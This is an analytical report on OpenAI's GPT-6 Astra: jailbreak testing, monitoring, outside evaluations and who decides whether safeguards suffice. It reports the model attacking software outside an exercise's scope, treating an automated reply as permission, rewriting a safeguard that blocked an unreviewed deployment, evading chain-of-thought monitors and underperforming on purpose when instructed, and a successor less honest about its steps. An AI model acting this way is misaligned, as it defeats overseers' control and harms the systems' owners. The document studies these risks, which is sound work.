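OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and tested it on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. Astra refused a smaller share of these prompts than of the equivalent biology prompts, where it refused 97% to 98%. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and the test left out the other safeguards,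 so this calculation shows only why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

Several other safeguards back them up. One set of classifiers reads the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. A two-stage monitor, like the one in ChatGPT agent, screens all conversations for hacking as well as biology. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, since someone could split an attack into harmless-looking requests. For accounts that seem high risk, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter mode that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses.

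Four private companies tried to jailbreak the whole system, with more information about its decisions than an ordinary user would get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which were based on how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and how much it degraded the model. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI still thought it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist, and aimed to make them hard to find.

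### Watching the model itself

The second danger needs a different kind of protection, because a model may misbehave without any malicious request to refuse. OpenAI's main defence is training Astra to stay within the limits of its task. As a backup, OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

Inside the company, classifiers check all text Astra produces when it uses tools, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the monitor flags it. That is much shorter than the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack in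 the expert tests, but long enough for a model to delete data or send secrets elsewhere. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Anthropic reports about 1% for its newest weapons classifiers, which do the simpler task of recognising forbidden content.

Customers get a similar monitor, which can pause or end a task automatically when it detects serious misbehaviour. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review what the agent did and decide whether to resume. For software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. Some direct connections keep no record linking one request to the next, so the monitor can send a warning but cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it. OpenAI warned that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or catch it only after the harm is done, and that false alarms would sometimes interrupt legitimate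 work.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It can complete harder tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it is better at controlling what it writes when told to. In tests that asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as thinking about something unrelated, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes could, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, which would be a more serious failure. It released Astra anyway because other tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, so the company was relying more on Astra's good behaviour while being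 less able to check it.

### Daybreak Blue and the tiers of access

Defenders of computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers, so blocking every request for an exploit would also stop defenders from testing their own software. OpenAI therefore applied different safeguards to different users.

At launch, ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but the system blocked exploit writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders more of this access through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access programme for cybersecurity.

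With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. In the Daybreak Blue tier, it completed 92%. For authorised exercises in which a security team attacks its own organisation, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. However, Daybreak Blue still has some restrictions. In a separate test of advanced hacking requests of any kind, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

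Given these figures, the vetting is an important safeguard in its own right, because someone who took over a Daybreak Blue account could get exploits that the standard version almost always withholds. OpenAI planned for stolen accounts, and individual members must turn on extra account security before they get the wider access. It also keeps monitoring members, and was taking steps to exclude high-risk organisations and countries. It did not report how often its vetting wrongly approves someone, which would complement the 91.5% figure for refusals.

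### Two pictures of Astra's behaviour

In *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card that it published on release day, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more worrying result on 28 September. Before release, it had tested Astra on difficult security exercises in a simulation that involved no real systems, with the classifiers meant to block hacking turned off. Astra attacked software outside the scope of the exercise 29.2% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Supply chain attacks reach their victims through software that the victims trust.

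| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
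| Completed an attack on software outside the scope of a simulated exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past programming tasks with each model and flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra was flagged 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

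The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's planted targets were parts of the test's own infrastructure, like those its agents had attacked in July. OpenAI did not train Astra on such traps specifically, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and Astra may have learned to recognise this sort of shortcut. In AISI's simulation, the model seemed to have stumbled on an open internet connection after earlier attempts had failed. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on ability as well as willingness, and Sol may have completed fewer partly because it was less capable.

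Astra went out of scope much less often when its instructions were clearer. In preliminary results that AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The published 29.2% is much higher than either. AISI had been running follow-up experiments, so the figures may come from different set-ups, and the difference is not evidence that Astra changed.

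Astra usually considered whether its actions were in scope and often asked for permission. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is a good sign, but a model is not under much control if it treats an automatic reply as consent.

The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, it might behave better in a real environment. AISI said it did not know how much this belief influenced Astra, and noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly decided that part of a real environment was fake before acting outside their authorised scope. AISI's *Incident Report* from August describes real harm from its own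 testing, when agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

The same doubt weakens OpenAI's good results. Astra showed awareness that it was in a test in 9.6% of the replayed programming tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI looked only at replayed tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some reassurance, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

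OpenAI included AISI's preliminary findings and their limits in the system card but left them out of the shorter summary. It regarded Astra's training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. On 9 September it revised the card to stress that a model that shows no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere. AISI agreed that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw, but warned that monitoring and containment could become less dependable as models improve. OpenAI has since suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of similar concerns, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

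AISI's result shows that OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol fails in a situation closely resembling the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had already caused real damage. It does not show that Astra is worse aligned overall.

### A harder test in December

The strongest outside evidence for the Critical designation came after the release. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built with the security firm SpecterOps as AISI's hardest test yet. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it had no planted way in. AISI gave the models one goal, to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and no instructions on how to do it.

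GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A perfect score in 11 runs could still reflect a true success rate of about 76%, but the gap from Sol is clear. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These prices would deter very few attackers, so stopping the rest depends on the safeguards.

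AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which had not happened in any earlier test of this kind. This behavior comes close to the second part of OpenAI's definition, in which a model is given a broad goal and devises and carries out a new strategy against a hardened target.

The test had important limits. A configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. The network had no human defenders, lacked some protections that companies normally use, and was smaller and simpler than most real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped AISI review the network's security design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. It still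 told British organisations to reassess their risks. AISI had expected the test to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

OpenAI, which had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before, replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. It said wider access required an additional safety review. This is a fair answer about ordinary customers, who cannot switch off the classifiers, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's own laboratories, where researchers switch them off to measure what a model can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from such a test.

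## Who decides that the safeguards are enough

OpenAI promised an extra safety review before widening access to Astra, but that review is internal, like those behind its earlier releases. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests and judged whether the protections were good enough. Outsiders advised them. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow the rules they publish.

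### From test result to launch

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI write a report on what a model can do and, if it has crossed a threshold, another on how well the protections work. Senior people then accept the case or ask for more. The table compares these steps in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who comments on the reports | Internal teams and outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which recommends a decision |
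| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| What the board does | Hears the decision before launch, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Who approves changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, after the group's recommendation |
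| Where staff report violations | To the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if they wish | Through the company's policy for raising concerns |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making the policy work. The officer proposes changes to it, approves releases under it, interprets unclear wording, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The officer may therefore have to investigate a decision he or she approved. Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to members of the board. It also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

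The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, receives the reports and advises on changes to the policy. Neither the Trust nor the board votes on a release under the policy. Both can object when they hear of a decision, and the board has its ordinary powers over the chief executive, but its only formal power under the policy is over the policy's text. In October 2024 Anthropic decided against having the board approve the tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often.

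OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a more formal reviewer, but it depends on the people it advises. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch. It can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion, which OpenAI's framework calls a "filibuster", because the leadership may decide without it.

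The OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy, though critics doubt that the directors are independent enough to use it. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on certain conditions. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns on the restructuring, reports in its *Update* (2026) that one condition was that directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), also written by campaigners, objects that nine of the 11 directors of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of its for-profit company. One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

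### Who has stopped a release

Neither company has disclosed a case in which its board overturned a release or its chief executive overruled the reviewers. The clearest example of a launch stopped by internal tests is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken in a task, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

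Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described the decision to pull Astra 6.1 as part of the normal course of business. If so, he and the safety staff agreed. The case is good evidence that internal testing can stop a launch, but it isn't evidence that anyone could stop one the chief executive wanted.

### One company in every role

There are good reasons to leave these decisions with the developer. Its staff know the model best, can see confidential material about weapons and security, and can act within hours. Companies have also been willing to treat a threshold as crossed without proof of the capability, as they did for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

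Developers were less strict with themselves about safeguards than about declaring crossings, because a company loses little by declaring a crossing if its protections are ready, but would lose the launch if it found them inadequate. Anthropic, for example, decided for itself how to read the ASL-3 standard and narrowed its rule on insiders just before the rule had to apply. An independent judge would therefore matter most in deciding whether safeguards are enough.

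Outsiders can't make a company declare a crossing either. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical definition for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, agreed. OpenAI made its first Critical finding in September, about a different model, Astra. The critics may have been wrong, since one successful attack doesn't show that a model can break into "many" hardened systems. But OpenAI made the decision, and the critics had no way to appeal it.

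### What outside testers could do

Government institutes and outside specialists tested Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra before launch. Their work led to fixes, such as OpenAI's patches for jailbreaks AISI had found, but they had no say in whether the models were released. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent while AISI was still waiting for the updated system, and launched Astra after AISI had told it that the model sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of an exercise.

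In their policies, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders little more than consultation. Anthropic promised to consult outside experts while preparing its assessments, but said only that it "may" do so before a final decision. OpenAI promised outside testing "when available and feasible" for launches that it thought warranted it. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts what they think of the evidence, but does not have to.

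Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, but not to ask its permission. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewers could catch a missing report, but Anthropic excluded "substantive outcomes" from the review, so they would not judge whether a decision to release was right. Anthropic's 2026 policy adds Risk Reports with outside review.

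AISI is the most independent, because the British government funds it. But it relies on the companies to give it early access to their models and to provide the version that the public will get.

### How a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

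California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the state regular assessments of the risk from using its models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These assessments are confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

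A company still chooses its own thresholds and tests, decides which protections are adequate, and can change its framework. Johnston called the law's minimum requirements low, because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. Legislators removed mandatory third-party audits shortly before the bill passed, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted that catching a violation would depend "almost entirely" on an insider speaking up. That makes the law's whistleblower protections more important than its reporting rules.

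The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it and report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code gives outsiders a larger role than SB 53 does because it calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, but the developer still defines how much risk is acceptable.

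New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it has not applied to any of the launches so far. Under all three sets of rules, a company can face penalties for ignoring its own framework, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval before a launch.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

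SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model treated as High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to prevent harm that the model causes by itself, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research.

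OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the critics had misread a passage, though it admitted the passage was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had explained this reading in the report it published with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

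The framework's wording favours The Midas Project's reading. In its list of protections for a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" come from the column beside it, which describes the risk. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the description of a risk is some guide to the purpose of the safeguards, but it treats a background explanation as an exemption.

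OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and used the same argument to claim that the model met it. The framework lets a company show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient by establishing that the model lacks autonomous capability, and it suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. OpenAI instead read the requirement as not applying, so it had less to prove. This mattered because its tests were indirect, and The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

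Part of the allegation is hard for outsiders to check because the public can't see when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company, which is when the safeguards become necessary.

Calvin said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the launch. Anthropic's policy similarly lets the company resolve unintentionally ambiguous wording by following the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company aims to clarify the text in the next update. Under SB 53, a court could reject a company's reading of its own policy, but only if the attorney general brought a case. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no authority has announced action over the launch.

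### What changed after the complaint

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI still bases its release decisions on the separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents may make some of those practices harder to enforce, since a court could treat only the new one as binding.

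The new document soon led to another complaint. In it, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had found no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the tiers should appear in public reports and checking for them doesn't require interpreting an unclear sentence.

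California did sue OpenAI that November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. Attorney General Rob Bonta instead brought claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, much less than SB 53's maximum, along with court orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

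Bonta argues that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company's safety commitments can therefore be used against it even where SB 53 does not apply, much as Transformer had predicted. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

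In a separate case, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products unless a third party has approved its safety standards. That would let an outsider block a model, which neither company's policy allows.

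## Whether any crossing led to a pause

None of the first models to cross a threshold needed a regulator's approval, so the developer's own policy was the main thing that could have stopped a launch. The table lists the first model that Anthropic or OpenAI treated as having reached each threshold. All four went on general release.

| Model | Threshold | Wording of the finding | Protections added | Days from announced finding to release | Who got access |
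|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | CBRN-3 | "Could not conclusively rule out" | ASL-3: classifiers for biological weapons, over 100 security controls | 0 | General release |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High, biological and chemical | No "definitive evidence", treated as High | Stricter refusals, two monitors, account bans | 0 | General release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High, cybersecurity | No "definitive evidence", could not rule it out | Refusals, classifiers, risky requests sent to a weaker model | 0 | General release, with wider access for vetted security staff |
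| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August, "meets" on 1 September | Isolated test environments, monitoring of all agent use, stricter refusals | 27 after "cannot rule out", 2 after "meets" | General release for ordinary work, a small group for advanced hacking |

The zeros mean only that the company announced the finding and the model on the same day, not that it rushed. If Anthropic had held Opus 4 for a month while engineers fixed a classifier, nobody outside would have known. Of the four, only Astra's possible crossing became public while the model was still unreleased, so outsiders can count the days only for Astra.

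### Models that developers held back in 2026

Developers released their models after all four crossings, but Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed, narrowed or withheld several models in 2026. A pause can stop training, internal use or release, and press reports often don't distinguish between these. The table leaves out OpenAI's August holds on Astra, which began with the Hugging Face attack and widened when the company could not rule out Critical capability.

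| Case | What stopped | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | General release | February to June | Cyber risk, with no formal threshold for it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Availability of a model already released | Successor models were on sale by November | A US government directive |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer | Cyber evaluations and some training | Several weeks for the training | Incidents |
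| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Training and evaluation | Not stated | Incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | For good, though GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Alignment tests |
| Anthropic's newest models, autumn | General release | Still in force on 30 November | Safeguards against misuse too weak |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining, the initial stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment |

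Of the holds with a known end, the one on Mythos was the longest. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release in April. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. Outsiders could see the limited release, but Amodei is their only source for the February date. The concern was hacking, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses the cyber risks that Mythos Preview revealed. Anthropic had thresholds for weapons and for the automation of AI research but none for hacking, so the hold looks like a judgement about one model rather than the result of an if-then rule.

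Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after a US directive, the only case in which a government caused a pause. A company can obey a government whether or not it has a safety policy, so the suspension is not evidence about Anthropic's own rules.

Incidents interrupted training at both companies. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had taken unauthorised actions in three cyber tests, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set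 security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios added that neither company was stopping.

Two weeks before it disclosed these pauses, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had paused certain training environments, not its models as a whole.

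OpenAI's September pause was broader. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it had stopped "training and evaluation of our most capable models" for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It did not mention an incident, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of them, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI hasn't said how long the pause lasted, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so at least some of this work had resumed by then.

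GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled over concerns about its honesty, is the only model in the table that a developer withheld permanently. The decision was unrelated to any threshold crossing, because no capability threshold in OpenAI's framework concerns honesty and the company had already approved the safeguards for a Critical model in the same family.

### Anthropic's two holds in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model and, separately, had paused the general release of new advanced models. Many headlines described the two holds as one.

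The pretraining delay gave Anthropic time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said he still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies had to slow down enough to develop AI safely. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

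Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. That's correct, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. But the commentary also points to the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk that one in an essay mostly doesn't.

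Six weeks is a substantial delay because, as Amodei pointed out, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, the progress lost in six weeks would have taken about twelve weeks to make the year before.

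However, Anthropic was not giving up current sales. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Investors did not seem to think the delay was expensive either. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but index funds also had to buy the stock, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

The hold on release matters more for if-then policies, because they are supposed to make a company wait when its safeguards are too weak. Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But neither report names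 the models or a threshold, so nobody can check the decision against a written rule. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause, so the delays were voluntary, though its old policy would have required them.

Developers therefore do not always release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but none is known to have permanently withheld one for that reason.

### What a run of releases can show

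If safeguards were always ready before a model crossed a threshold, a company with a binding policy against releasing dangerous models without adequate safeguards would have the same public record as a company with an empty policy that would release them regardless, even after a hundred launches. The two would behave differently only if a model crossed the threshold before its safeguards were ready.

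An observer who can't see whether the safeguards are ready can still learn something from the releases. Let *q* be the chance that a company's safeguards are unready when a model crosses. The binding company then releases with probability 1 − *q* and the empty one with probability 1. After *n* releases in a row,

odds that the policy is binding = starting odds × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

An observer might start with a 50% estimate that developers would pause if their safeguards were unready, and then see four releases. How much the estimate should fall depends on *q*, the probability that safeguards are unready at a given crossing. If *q* is zero, the estimate stays at 50%. If *q* is 10%, the odds fall to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66 to 1, which is a probability of 40%. If *q* is 30%, the probability falls to 19%. People who disagree about what the releases show may be disagreeing about *q*.

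A company can keep *q* low by building its safeguards early, as these policies were meant to encourage, or by relaxing what counts as ready. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the policy had no definition as detailed as the promise required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current text did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4.

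Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold with one condition unmet under the 2023 text, but it met all the conditions in the 2025 text. Anthropic made the change seven months before the release and published a marked-up version, so it is weak evidence of deliberate evasion. The narrowing of the insider rule eight days before the launch looks worse. Still, both edits removed a condition that could have tested whether the policy was binding.

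Pauses should be interpreted as cautiously as releases. A company with an empty policy might still stop training after its agents attack someone else's computers, because it fears lawsuits, bad press or its own staff. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought the summer pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI resulted directly from an open letter calling for slower development. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses as a possible success for the letter but wished the companies would act before an incident next time. A pause after an incident shows that a company can stop, and perhaps that it will when outsiders are watching, but not that a written rule made it stop.

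Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These are if-then promises too, and each depends on the company that made it recognising that the condition has been met. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice if he were wrong about safety. He similarly objected that testing, which all the large developers already do, does not constrain them unless someone has to act on a bad result.

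### How near Astra came to the deciding case

Astra's crossing is the only one of the four for which the developer admitted that some protections were missing. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it had not previously monitored every training run and internal use in which its models could use tools. It had extended monitoring to all such use of Astra only on 7 August, when it also paused the internal work that did not meet its new controls.

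The developer stopped part of its internal work when a model had crossed a threshold, or might have, before the safeguards were ready. A company with an empty policy would not be expected to do this, since no customer or regulator was demanding it and the company said the delays were costly. Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outran safety.

The episode is not a clean test. OpenAI had already stopped some of the same work because of the Hugging Face attack, and it is unclear how much it would have stopped without the attack. The framework also required development to halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced its new controls together with the finding, so it could claim to have met that condition almost as soon as the rule applied.

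Release was even less of a test of whether a crossing would lead to a pause, because OpenAI had never publicly held both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate. By 10 August OpenAI was saying that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), although the tests of its safeguards were not finished. It then declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

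OpenAI was also still writing the standard for its protections, and by 18 August it had not yet revised its framework. In the same month, it was building the protections, deciding how good they had to be and judging whether they were good enough. That may have been unavoidable with a new kind of risk, but it made the standard unlikely to be stricter than OpenAI could meet.

To show clearly that its policy can delay a release, a company would have to postpone a publicly known release date because a safeguard failed its tests shortly before that date, even though a competitor was about to launch something similar. OpenAI had published no release date for Astra, so outsiders don't know how many of the 27 days were delay.

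### The cost of safeguards and the cost of a pause

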